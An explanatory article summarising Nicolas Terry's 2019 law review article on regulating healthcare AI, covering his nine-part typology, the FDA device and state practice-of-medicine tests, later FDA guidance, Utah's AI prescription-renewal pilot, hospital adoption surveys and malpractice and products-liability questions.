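# Nicolas Terry's "Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots" (2019) and its regulatory proposals

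## The article and the healthcare AI it describes

*Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots* (2019) is a law review article by Nicolas Terry on how the United States regulates artificial intelligence in medicine and how it should. Terry was then a professor of health law at Indiana University. He had testified before Congress in 2016 on the regulation of mobile health apps, according to the University of Louisville's *Nicolas P. Terry, B.A., LL.M*.

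The article grew out of a roundtable on AI, robotics and telemedicine at Yale Law School in November 2018. Blake (2020), who presented work on care robots there, records that the school's Solomon Center for Health Law and Policy hosted the event with the Information Society Project. *Abbe Gluck, Michael Froomkin, Nicholson Price on 'The Week in Health Law'* (Terry, 2018) introduces the first of two podcast episodes about the roundtable. Terry dated a first draft of the article January 23, 2019, and revised it that June. The *Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law, and Ethics* and the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* published the article that fall in a joint special issue, alongside papers on informed consent, suicide prediction and digital health.

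Terry's thesis starts from the legal tests for whether a product is a *device* and whether an activity is the *practice of medicine*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, has authority over devices, which are products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body. The practice of medicine covers activities, such as diagnosis and treatment, that state law reserves to licensed people. Software that diagnoses a patient from their data is a machine doing a licensed person's work, and Terry thinks neither test is a proper way to weigh its risks and benefits. Both tests also treat people and their tools as separate, though medical decisions increasingly come from the two together. Terry would therefore abandon or supplement both tests for AI and build one broad system of AI regulation on agreed ethical principles.

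### What Terry counts as healthcare AI

Terry uses "healthcare AI" to cover AI software, machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) and AI-driven robots in healthcare. Terry borrows a working definition from the European Commission, in which an AI system takes in data about its surroundings, interprets the data and decides on the best action towards a goal that people have given it. On this view, the difference between software and robots matters little because the underlying technology is the same.

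Terry does not think today's surgical "robots" deserve that name, although they are the first example most people would think of. The name suggests autonomy, but these machines are remote-control instruments that make no decisions of their own. They translate a surgeon's movements into very small ones inside the patient's body. Discussion of healthcare AI tends to concentrate on large projects such as IBM's Watson Health or Google's DeepMind and to overlook the phone apps and smartwatches that increasingly contain AI too. Terry expects few healthcare robots to be humanoid and says that classifying them by what they resemble is likely an error.

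The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US physicians' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because, it says, the technology enhances a clinician's decisions. Terry objects that the term presupposes that the physician will stay in charge.

### Nine kinds of technology

In an earlier article, Terry (2018), in *Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle*, had grouped healthcare technologies by what they are: apps and wearables, networked sensors, data analytics, robotics, and AI. The 2019 typology groups them mainly by the human work they take over. It follows *substitution*, meaning that AI takes over, wholly or partly, a task that a person does, and it runs from the work where Terry expected this soonest to the work where it would come last. (Terry at one point describes the order as "ascending likelihood of mass adoption", which read literally would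 put surgery first. The rest of the article makes the intended direction clear.)

Terry's list begins with *administrative* AI, which makes appointments, bills patients and requests payment from insurers. He also expected digital assistants to improve note-taking, so that doctors would rely less on human scribes. *Custodial* robots include the driverless carts that pull laundry around a hospital. The next category is *apps, wearables and chatbots*. The chatbots Terry describes parse a patient's account of symptoms, search a large database for matching conditions, and recommend either a pharmacy remedy or a visit to a doctor. *Caregiving* machines range from talking companions for older people to RIBA, a robot that can lift and carry a person.

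Terry's *research and education* category includes robot patients that show symptoms and respond to a medical student's actions. *Clinical data analytics* searches large stores of records. In the study Terry cites, researchers used almost a quarter of a million electronic patient records from two hospitals, containing some 47 billion data points, to predict with high accuracy which patients would die in hospital, stay unusually long or return unexpectedly. *Imaging, pathology and radiology* suit AI because the work is largely pattern recognition. In 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from scans of the retina.

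Terry saw AI's first major impact on medicine in *predictive diagnosis*. Much of the software that advised clinicians in 2019 applied fixed rules, such as "for condition A use treatment Y" or "for condition B never use treatment Z". Such rules come from averages. Treatment Y is recommended because it helps more people than it harms, and Z is ruled out because it harms more than it helps. Some patients therefore get a treatment that is bad for them, and others miss one that would have worked. A program trained on enough cases could predict which patients a treatment would help or harm, and improve as results came in. Terry's examples include predicting diabetes and heart disease earlier.

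The last item on the list is *procedural AI*, mainly surgery. Researchers had shown by 2016 that a robot could stitch soft tissue autonomously, but Terry thought humans would probably continue to perform procedures longer than other medical work. The field's first controversy involved Sedasys, an automated anaesthesia machine with FDA approval, which its maker withdrew from the market after anaesthesiologists opposed it.

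Terry treats the order as loose. The categories overlap considerably, and some applications may "jump ahead", so AI could displace an apparently safe medical specialty early. This flexibility makes the typology more plausible but harder to refute.

### The limits of substitution

Terry attaches three caveats to the idea. What a machine replaces does not determine its legal category, so software that takes over a medical procedure is not necessarily practising medicine. It does not determine the machine's risk either, because a robot that replaces a harmless food trolley may still be dangerous. Terry also wants regulators to look at the risks and benefits of the AI itself.

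Substitution also means something different where there is no doctor to replace. A diagnostic app saves a patient in a rich country a trip to the clinic, but in a poor country it may be the first organised healthcare that many people can get. Terry adds that the two situations may converge as health systems in rich countries come under strain, and points to the British National Health Service, which had begun to use the app-based service Babylon Health.

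Terry's last caveat concerns future AI. He argues that people build machines to do what people already do because they know no other processes to copy. Later AI, probably designed by other AI, may do things that replace no human task, and a typology based on substitution could not classify it.

A different objection came from the same Yale event. In *Four Roles for Artificial Intelligence in the Medical System*, Price (2018) called worries about replacement "probably overblown" and thought it more productive to ask how physicians and AI should work together. Price's article in the special issue accordingly sorts medical AI by what it contributes: it can advance medical knowledge, bring specialist skill to non-specialists, automate drudgery or allocate scarce resources. The two schemes can classify the same program very differently. Terry would count a retinal scanner in a family doctor's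 office as imaging, which comes fairly late in his order of substitution. Price could count it as a way to offer a specialist's skill where no specialist works, without anyone having to lose a job.

Terry's greatest fear is what Terry calls *AI primacy*, the point at which AI takes over aspects of healthcare decision-making from clinicians. In software that advises doctors, Terry treats it as a sign of primacy if the program does more than support or recommend, or if the doctor can no longer independently review the basis for its recommendations. Primacy and substitution can occur separately. A laundry cart may completely replace a porter without making any medical decisions, while a doctor who signs off on advice that nobody in the building can check keeps the job but no longer makes the decision. Terry gives no date for AI primacy but wants new regulation in place before it arrives.

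### Payment and markets

Terry argues that the adoption of a healthcare technology in the United States depends as much on whether insurers will pay for it as on direct regulation. A technology that works and is legal may still go unused if insurers won't cover it. The article's classic example is telehealth, or care at a distance, which was "finally showing potential for growth" only after Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, announced in October 2018 that it would pay for remote monitoring of patients at home. Medicare's decisions have extra influence because private insurers often follow them.

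Insurers generally pay for "medically necessary" care and refuse experimental treatments. Terry expected them to be slow to pay for AI without strong evidence of its comparative effectiveness (how well it works against the alternatives) or its cost-effectiveness (how much health benefit it provides for the money). Insurers had fewer doubts about using AI themselves, and already used it to detect fraud.

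A product can also run into trouble in the market, as IBM found with Watson for Oncology. A February 2019 Harvard Law School event notice said the system was meant to help clinicians find the essential information in patients' records and explore treatment options for 13 cancers. Terry collects press reports of its problems. A celebrated partnership with the MD Anderson Cancer Center went on hold after cost problems and missed goals. Reporters who obtained internal IBM documents wrote that the software often recommended erroneous treatments, and that IBM had not trained it on enough patient data or treatment guidelines. It also had trouble extracting information from the free text of medical records. By 2018 IBM was reportedly laying off staff in its Watson health division and scaling back its business with hospitals.

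Markets may not weed out bad medical AI, and Terry does not claim that they do. The reports about Watson came after hospitals had started working with it, and some of its competitors faced little market pressure. DeepMind lost $164 million in 2016 and $368 million in 2017, but its parent company could cover those losses from other businesses. Governments can also support useful technology that is unprofitable, as Congress did in 2009 when it subsidised electronic health records. Terry suggests that a similar measure could help an AI tool that would save public money but earn hospitals little.

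### The predicted order against use in 2025 and 2026

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) provides the best check on Terry's order. It uses responses from 2,203 hospitals to a national survey conducted from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the country. About 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI. The table lists Terry's categories beside the nearest uses in the survey. The match is approximate. For instance, early detection of sepsis falls under inpatient risks in the survey but would also fit Terry's predictive diagnosis.

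| Terry's order (2019) | Nearest use in the 2025 hospital survey | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrative | Notes drafted from recorded visits; scheduling; billing | 73%; 53%; 53% |
| 2. Custodial | No question | – |
| 3. Apps, wearables, chatbots | Health monitoring; patient-facing chatbot | 39%; 32% |
| 4. Caregiving | No question | – |
| 5. Research and education | No question | – |
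| 6. Clinical data analytics | Predicting inpatients' risks; finding high-risk outpatients | 70%; 59% |
| 7. Imaging | Help with interpreting images | 55% |
| 8. Predictive diagnosis | Clinical decision support; recommending treatments | 54%; 41% |
| 9. Procedural | No question | – |

Terry was right about notes. Ambient documentation, in which software listens to a visit and drafts the clinical record, was the most common use. The rest of Terry's order was less accurate. Risk prediction was nearly as common as note-taking, and hospitals used AI on medical images about as often as for scheduling or billing, which Terry placed six steps before imaging. An earlier survey, reported by Poon, Lemak, Rojas and colleagues (2025) in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, found that 90% of responding health systems had deployed imaging AI in at least some areas, compared with 67% for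 sepsis detection and 60% for ambient notes. That survey covered only about 43 organisations, many of them very large, so the national figures are a better guide to the typical hospital.

Terry's prediction about chatbots looks the most clearly wrong, though a hospital survey is a poor way to test it because patients get most apps and wearables for themselves. There is little evidence either way on custodial robots. In an international survey, *Global Adoption, Promotion, Impact, and Deployment of AI in Patient Care* (2025), respondents most often named diagnosis as a current use of AI (49%) and mentioned cleaning toilets and emptying bedpans only as ideas for the future.

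Physicians' answers fit Terry's order better than the hospitals' do. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, and only 17% used it for help with diagnosis. That 17% is lower than the hospital figures partly because a hospital counts as a user if a single department has the tool. But the physicians' most common use, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which has no obvious place in Terry's 2019 typology. The chatbots Terry described matched symptoms to conditions and then followed rules, whereas a language model that drafts notes, answers patients' messages and summarises the literature falls into several of the nine categories.

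Hospitals have also adopted AI faster than Terry's remark about healthcare's "dismal record" of adopting new technology would suggest, although Terry did assume that AI would move faster than earlier technologies. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had generative AI (the kind that writes text) built into their electronic records, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which Richwine and colleagues cite. A year later the share was 61%, or 77% with stand-alone tools included. The adoption figures support Terry's point about markets. Other things being equal, hospitals with the highest operating margins were about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than other hospitals, and customers of Epic, the leading supplier of electronic records, were about 17 points more likely than customers of its competitors.

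All these figures measure use, which doesn't establish substitution, because a radiologist may still read every scan the software has read. They are even weaker evidence of primacy, since a hospital can report using a decision tool without reporting how often its doctors overrule it. More recently, Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported in November on a new survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned about losing skills to AI. A doctor who has lost the skill to check a recommendation meets one of Terry's two signs of AI primacy, even if the software explains its recommendations well.

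## "Device" and "practice of medicine": the two tests for who regulates

Terry thinks software that makes medical decisions fits neither the device test nor the practice-of-medicine test well. Regulators had begun to adjust the tests by 2019, but he argues that the adjustments kept the old categories and would work less well as AI improved.

Federal device law and state licensing law have no formal link, yet each relies on the other. The FDA says that it does not regulate the practice of medicine, including which physicians may use a device. But some devices, such as contact lenses, need a prescription from someone with a state licence, and Terry finds it hard to imagine the FDA allowing over-the-counter sales of a surgical robot. The arrangement works as long as a licensed person prescribes or operates the device.

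### The device test

Congress gave the FDA its authority over devices in 1976. Because the definition of a device depends on a product's intended use, it covers everything from tongue depressors to robotic surgical systems. Terry cites Price's earlier argument that this piecemeal approach regulates some new technologies too heavily and others too lightly.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the definition. Terry thinks this achieved little, because most of the excluded software, such as billing programs and fitness trackers, was software that the FDA had already signalled it might leave alone. The contested exclusion is for *clinical decision support*, software that gives a clinician recommendations about a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

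- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

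IBM reportedly lobbied for this part of the Act, and Terry presumes the company would claim the exclusion for Watson because Watson only assists physicians. Terry expects that claim to weaken as the AI improves. In draft guidance from 2017, the FDA considered the last condition unmet if a recommendation rested on non-public information, or on information the clinician could not be expected to understand. A system that finds relationships no doctor could reconstruct may give better advice, but it would be less likely to qualify for the exclusion. At the point of AI primacy, the system would return to the FDA's control under the Act.

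That is arguably how an exclusion should work, since it ends when doctors can no longer check the software. The stronger part of Terry's complaint is that the Act leaves the boundary uncertain, and the FDA has to keep redrawing it through non-binding guidance.

A single review before sale is also a poor guide to how adaptive software will later behave, because the software continues to learn after sale and may come to read the same scan differently. The AI products that the FDA had allowed on the market by 2019 used "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker changes them. For adaptive algorithms, the FDA proposed in an April 2019 discussion paper to review the maker's protocol for developing the algorithm and to require monitoring of the changes.

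That proposal borrowed from the Precertification Program (Pre-Cert), the main part of the FDA's digital health plan under Scott Gottlieb, its commissioner from 2017 to 2019. Pre-Cert would certify manufacturers for "excellence", including in how they tested for safety, as a substitute for approving each device. The FDA conceded that its approach to hardware did not suit software that makers revise quickly. Nathan Cortez examined the agency's efforts in a companion article, *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*. Terry credits Gottlieb with pushing hard for reform, and thinks the plan matches Price's preference for moderate review before sale and robust monitoring afterwards.

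Terry also reports a worry about how fast the FDA approves devices. The Associated Press found in 2018 that annual approvals of new devices had tripled under a policy of being "first in the world" to approve them. It argued that the FDA was relying on less rigorous studies, while the agency's safety warning letters had fallen by 80%. These figures cover devices in general and do not prove that worse products reached patients. They matter for Pre-Cert because an agency that checks less before sale has to enforce more afterwards.

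### The practice of medicine

Besides diagnosis and treatment, the practice of medicine in most states includes prescribing or administering drugs, performing surgery, giving a medical opinion, and presenting oneself as authorised to practise. A robot reportedly passed China's medical licensing examination in 2017, but Terry thinks we can learn little from this about actual practice. The harder question is whether software can practise medicine in the legal sense. Licensing statutes tend to use the word "person", so a court might hold that they do not cover software. Terry expects the opposing side to look for the human or company using the AI.

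A related rule in some states, the ban on the *corporate practice of medicine*, may matter more. Under this ban, a corporation, which cannot hold a medical licence, may neither practise medicine nor employ physicians to do so. The ban is meant to protect physicians' independent judgement and the quality of care. Terry presumes that healthcare AI would at some point violate it, and that some AI businesses could not use the common exception for licensed hospitals. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) suggests that states may revive the doctrine, which was not written with AI in mind, to limit AI that works without direct clinician supervision.

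*Scope of practice*, the range of work that a licence permits, offers a more flexible model. Some states let nurse practitioners diagnose and treat patients without physician involvement. Others require them to follow protocols or have a physician review samples of their work. Terry describes how a state could similarly allow an autonomous AI system to treat certain diseases under a physician's supervision or within limits that physicians set, but expressly declines to endorse the idea.

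Medical boards will regulate doctors who use AI even if they do not regulate the AI itself. Terry expects boards to look for conflicts of interest and breaches of confidentiality, and to want physicians to remain in charge. Some board members may also use their powers to protect their own or their colleagues' incomes. Terry cites disputes over contact lenses and telemedicine as precedents.

Antitrust law places a modest limit on a licensing board's power to reserve work for doctors. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a board run mainly by practising dentists had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that such a board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A properly supervised board, or a legislature, could still reserve the work for doctors.

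### A chatbot with no clinician

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that questions a patient about chest pain, names a likely cause and advises on treatment, and no clinician sees the conversation. *Artificial Professional Advice*, Haupt's article in the same special issue, discusses a similar product, Dr. A.I., which people could consult through Amazon's Alexa. Its disclaimer stated that it was "not a doctor" and did not provide medical advice or diagnosis. Haupt thought users might rely on it anyway, and might take a single spoken answer as the correct one where a website would have listed several possibilities.

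The hypothetical chatbot meets the device test fairly easily because its purpose is diagnosis. The Cures Act exclusion does not apply because the advice goes to a patient, and the FDA states that software giving such recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The company could still point to a disclaimer like Dr. A.I.'s, but the FDA can consider other evidence of intended use. Intended use is much harder to establish for a general-purpose chatbot that people also ask about chest pain. The FDA may also choose not to enforce its requirements against software it considers low-risk.

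Licensing law gives a stranger result, because it might leave the chatbot alone or forbid it altogether, regardless of how often it is right. Diagnosis is the practice of medicine, but if software is not a "person", the chatbot has broken no law. If a court looks instead for the person using it, the most obvious user is the patient, who needs no licence to self-diagnose. Otherwise, a court could find that the company was practising without a licence, which it could not obtain in a state that bans the corporate practice of medicine.

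The case supports Terry's thesis, though unevenly. The device test at least leads to a review of safety and effectiveness if the FDA chooses to act, but it cannot give the patient someone who owes them a doctor's duties.

### Regulating AI like a professional

Other scholars would start from those duties. Bambauer's *Dr. Robot* (2018) considers regulating AI like professionals, with licensing before a product reaches the market and malpractice liability afterwards. As The Regulatory Review's *Doctors or Devices?* summarises the reasoning, conventional devices take measurements or administer treatments, whereas medical AI is often a "knowledge device" that combines data and gives advice, which makes it more like a doctor.

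According to The Regulatory Review, Bambauer finds that some of a doctor's duties transfer to medical AI better than others. Competence transfers most easily, because it covers the same ground as the FDA's review of safety and efficacy and is partly a test of memorising large amounts of information, which computers do easily. Confidentiality is harder to transfer, because medical AI is valuable partly for finding new patterns in many patients' pooled records, which full confidentiality would prevent.

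Doctors must also sometimes warn third parties about a danger a patient poses. AI that monitors people continuously could detect many more such dangers, but a company whose customers want privacy may choose not to look for them. Conflicts of interest arise when the company that gives the advice also sells the treatment. Bambauer offers no detailed scheme and concludes that the main difficulty is these side issues, not the quality of treatment.

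Haupt would regulate the relationship between adviser and patient before regulating the technology. Licensing, malpractice liability, informed consent and the duty to serve the patient's interests exist to protect patients, who lack the knowledge to judge medical advice. Haupt would keep these rules wherever they still work. They work reasonably well for software that applies published guidelines, because the doctor can trace the recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Machine learning that advises patients directly poses the greatest challenge. Haupt stipulates that, for the time being, "the professional" remains the human being.

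That premise depends on the human's ability to supervise, and Haupt doubts the value of a supervisor who does not understand the technology. An anecdote in the article shows how easily the appearance of control can satisfy doctors. Some doctors resisted Watson because they did not want a computer telling them what to do, so IBM reprogrammed it to "come across as humble" by giving the percentage likelihood that its advice was useful and inviting doctors to look for themselves. An IBM executive recalled that the doctors were delighted with the change.

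Terry wants to avoid analogies with the scope of practice of doctors or nurse practitioners because they reuse "path dependent" language, meaning terms that survive because of past choices rather than because they suit the new problem. The article gives this point only a sentence, but it fits Terry's view that regulators should assess the risks and benefits of the AI itself. A nurse practitioner's licence also assumes a broad human education, whereas an algorithm may excel at one task and have no competence at the next. Terry expects disputes over whether AI designed for one task may perform another.

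The objection is weaker against Bambauer, because a legislature could require a company to keep patients' secrets and disclose its conflicts of interest without treating its software as a doctor. Terry and Haupt largely agree that existing law is weakest where AI advises patients with no professional involved, but they differ on whether to keep the old rules elsewhere.

Later work has continued in Haupt's direction. According to Bar-Ilan University's summary of a forthcoming article, *The Duty to Care*, accuracy and bias may be the central legal questions when AI detects tumours or summarises records. But AI that reassures frightened patients, monitors their symptoms and sometimes determines whether they seek human help also affects their trust and dependence.

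### FDA policy since 2019

The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022. It had struggled to run the programme under its existing powers and concluded that such an approach would need new legislation. This supports Terry, because Congress had built the law around individual products and the agency could not turn it into a system for certifying firms.

The old device test has worked better for adaptive algorithms. In December 2022 Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans*, in which a maker describes how it intends to modify a device and test the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The plans are close to what the agency proposed in 2019, and they remove much of the difficulty Terry described. But they work only for changes the maker can foresee,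 so an algorithm that learns in unplanned directions still needs a new review.

The decision-support exclusion has shifted in favour of software makers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued another version on January 29. It made the first revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

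Under the current version, software that gives a doctor only one recommendation still fails the third condition. But the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the FDA's examples, this leniency covers a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains under the agency's oversight. The leniency also covers software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but not from the image itself.

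The FDA says it treats urgent decisions more strictly because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A doctor in a hurry has less time to consider anything else. This makes risk part of the test, which Terry should welcome.

The fourth condition now looks easier for complex AI to meet than Terry expected. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. A successor to Watson might therefore improve a great deal and still be excluded from the definition of a device. But validation studies measure how often the software is right in general. They may not show whether it is right about a particular patient, which a doctor needs to know to exercise independent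 judgement.

Generative AI has brought the two tests closer together. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, seeking comments on how to assess their risks and evaluate them before and after sale. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the framework has two axes: how independently a device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. The Chamber, which represents businesses, called this "a meaningful conceptual advance" but insisted that it apply only to products that meet the statutory definition of a device. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

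Grading devices by independence and consequence answers part of Terry's complaint that regulators sort products into "safe" and "unsafe", but it also brings the FDA closer to doing the work of a licensing board. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators. Terry predicted this kind of trouble for rules that keep the two tests separate. Kim (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, goes further and calls it a "critical error" to force medical AI into device regulation at all.

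### Licences for software

Some legislators would settle the "person" question by statute. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the relevant state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the product. The bill would combine the two tests, keeping a role for both the device regulator and the state.

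Without waiting for Congress, Utah has begun a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible and that the safeguards include physician review of the AI's output for the first 250 patients. The task is narrower than the chatbot's because a renewal continues an existing prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the work as routine and guideline-based.

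The trial closely resembles the nurse-practitioner model that Terry declined to endorse, in that the state permits a limited set of tasks and physicians check some of the work. A Utah official says in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the state's Department of Commerce "draws and redraws those lines all the time", which suggests that licensing is more adaptable than Terry allowed.

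But Utah adapted it by granting one company relief from its rules, which leaves the general question open. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly says otherwise, and whether some states will respond by requiring a live, licensed human.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record from an in-person provider. It weighs the advantages of having the record against the information that clinicians nationwide usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison goes beyond legal categories to the risks and benefits of the AI itself, as Terry wanted. However, Utah can relax only its own rules. If Doctronic's software also meets the federal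 definition of a device, the company still has to satisfy the FDA.

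## Injury claims and patient data

FDA review and state licensing mostly operate before a patient is harmed. Afterwards, the patient can sue, and the type of claim depends on the defendant. *Malpractice* is a claim that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have. *Hospital liability* can be indirect, when a hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, or direct, when the hospital itself was careless, for instance in choosing its staff. *Products liability* applies to those who make or sell a defective product, and it is often strict, meaning the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness.

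Terry expects injured patients to sue clinicians, hospitals and AI developers. He outlines the questions courts will face but proposes no reform of liability law.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

Terry's main example concerns the da Vinci, a remote-controlled surgical robot. In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist in Washington State, used one to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 open prostate operations, but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Experts later testified that surgeons become confident with it after 150 to 250 procedures.

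The maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and told them to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. The maker also advised tilting patients steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not do this because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation. He needed a ventilator, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

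The doctors and the hospital settled, leaving the maker as the only defendant. A jury found that the maker had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a maker that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient, because the doctor is better placed to explain the risks. The maker argued that because it had warned Bildsten, it did not have to warn the hospital either.

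The Washington Supreme Court disagreed. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Owens (2017) wrote for the court that state law requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital had bought the product. The hospital also needed the warnings to decide which surgeons could use the machine. It had cleared Bildsten after two supervised operations, but two other hospitals in the state required three and four. The court held that strict liability governed the claim about inadequate warnings and ordered a new trial.

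Yeary (2017), writing on a drug and device law blog, called the decision "bizarre" and said no precedent supported a separate duty to warn hospitals. Other states may therefore not follow it. But the court's reasoning suits AI well, because a hospital that buys a diagnostic program has to decide who may use it, on which patients and after how much training. It can't do this properly if only the doctors know the risks. Terry uses the case to ask how hospitals and developers should divide responsibility for training doctors and setting the rules of use.

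### The questions Terry raises

Terry asks whether a robot could owe a patient a doctor's duties. The question arises from what Ryan Calo, a law professor, calls *social valence*, people's tendency to treat a robot as more than an object. If the law recognised this, a court might find that the robot had its own relationship with the patient, similar to a physician's. Terry does not say who would pay if the robot broke its duties, but presumably the company behind it would, since a robot has no money. The idea is less fanciful for software that talks to patients. According to Bar-Ilan University's summary of *The Duty to Care*, such software now explains discharge instructions and encourages patients to follow their treatment, which nurses also do.

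Terry also asks how far a doctor remains responsible when the doctor and an AI both contribute to a decision. He leaves the question open but suggests that the answer will change at the point of AI primacy, when the AI takes over.

Hospitals may face more claims of direct liability. They have traditionally argued that they are not directly liable for independent doctors who merely practise in their buildings. If AI supplements or replaces those doctors, courts may come to see the care as the hospital's own. A hospital could also be sued for *not* using AI, on the argument that reasonable care required a diagnostic algorithm. Such lawsuits could speed up adoption. Terry thinks litigation could move the cost of injuries from physicians to hospitals and developers. He expects cases about self-driving cars to give the first signs of when courts will blame the maker.

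Claims against developers raise the question of whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US injury law, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and an algorithm on its own is not tangible. Terry calls the issue complex and outside the article's scope, but thinks strict liability at least arguably covers off-the-shelf software that causes physical damage. Benny Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) cites Terry twice on this unsettled question, once alongside Ryan Abbott's observation that products liability may require a commercial product and exclude services. Chan draws on other sources for a solution.

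Even if software is a product, federal law may block the claim (*preemption*), depending on how the device reached the market. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that this approval rules out most products liability claims under state law. Other devices go through the *510(k)* route, in which the FDA clears a device because it is substantially similar to one already on sale. Patients can generally still sue over these. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, puts the average review at 1,200 hours for full approval and 20 hours for 510(k), so it makes some sense that only full approval protects the maker.

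Most AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, so preemption protects few of their makers. Terry adds that some caregiving and companion robots may not be devices. Their makers would avoid FDA regulation but would have no preemption defence and would face strict liability.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a program marks a chest scan as clear and a radiologist agrees. A year later the patient learns that the scan showed a small tumour.

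The most familiar claim is for malpractice against the radiologist. The patient must show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour and that earlier treatment would have helped. If the tumour was obvious, the software's mistake is unlikely to excuse the radiologist. The case is harder to decide if the tumour was subtle, because courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, and doctors are still developing customs for working with AI.

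The hospital is liable for the radiologist's negligence if it employs them. It might also be directly liable for failing to test the program on its own patients or to install an update. Kusterbeck describes a Stanford review of 51 malpractice cases that alleged physical injury from AI or other software. Most involved defective or malfunctioning software, including software that hospitals had failed to update. If the hospital had no such program, the patient could argue that it should have had one. This argument is stronger than in 2019 because so many hospitals now use AI on images, though common use alone does not prove that reasonable care requires it.

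The developer is the hardest defendant to sue successfully. Even if the court accepts that the program is a product, the patient still has to prove a defect, and a missed tumour is not enough because every detector misses some. The patient would probably need to show that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate, and both may require technical experts. In an earlier da Vinci case that Chan describes, the trial court refused to hear a physician experienced in robotic surgery because the physician did not have enough technical knowledge of the machine.

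A developer that warned the radiologist could rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, but in Washington it would also have to show that it had warned the hospital. The doctrine assumes that the doctor exercises independent judgement. Commentators whom Chan cites suggest that the doctor's role becomes "relatively passive" if they only pass on the machine's diagnosis, which would weaken the defence.

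The software licence may also help the developer. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, in which the licence for heart-disease prevention software left the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters, so the licence limited whom the patient could successfully sue, even though the patient had no say in it.

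Some developers accept responsibility voluntarily. According to Sharkey, the maker of IDx-DR, a program that reads retinal scans, insures itself and indemnifies doctors who use it. Sharkey finds it curious that the company bought malpractice insurance, the kind doctors carry, rather than products liability insurance. The choice is a small example of Terry's complaint that medical AI fits neither the device category nor the doctor category.

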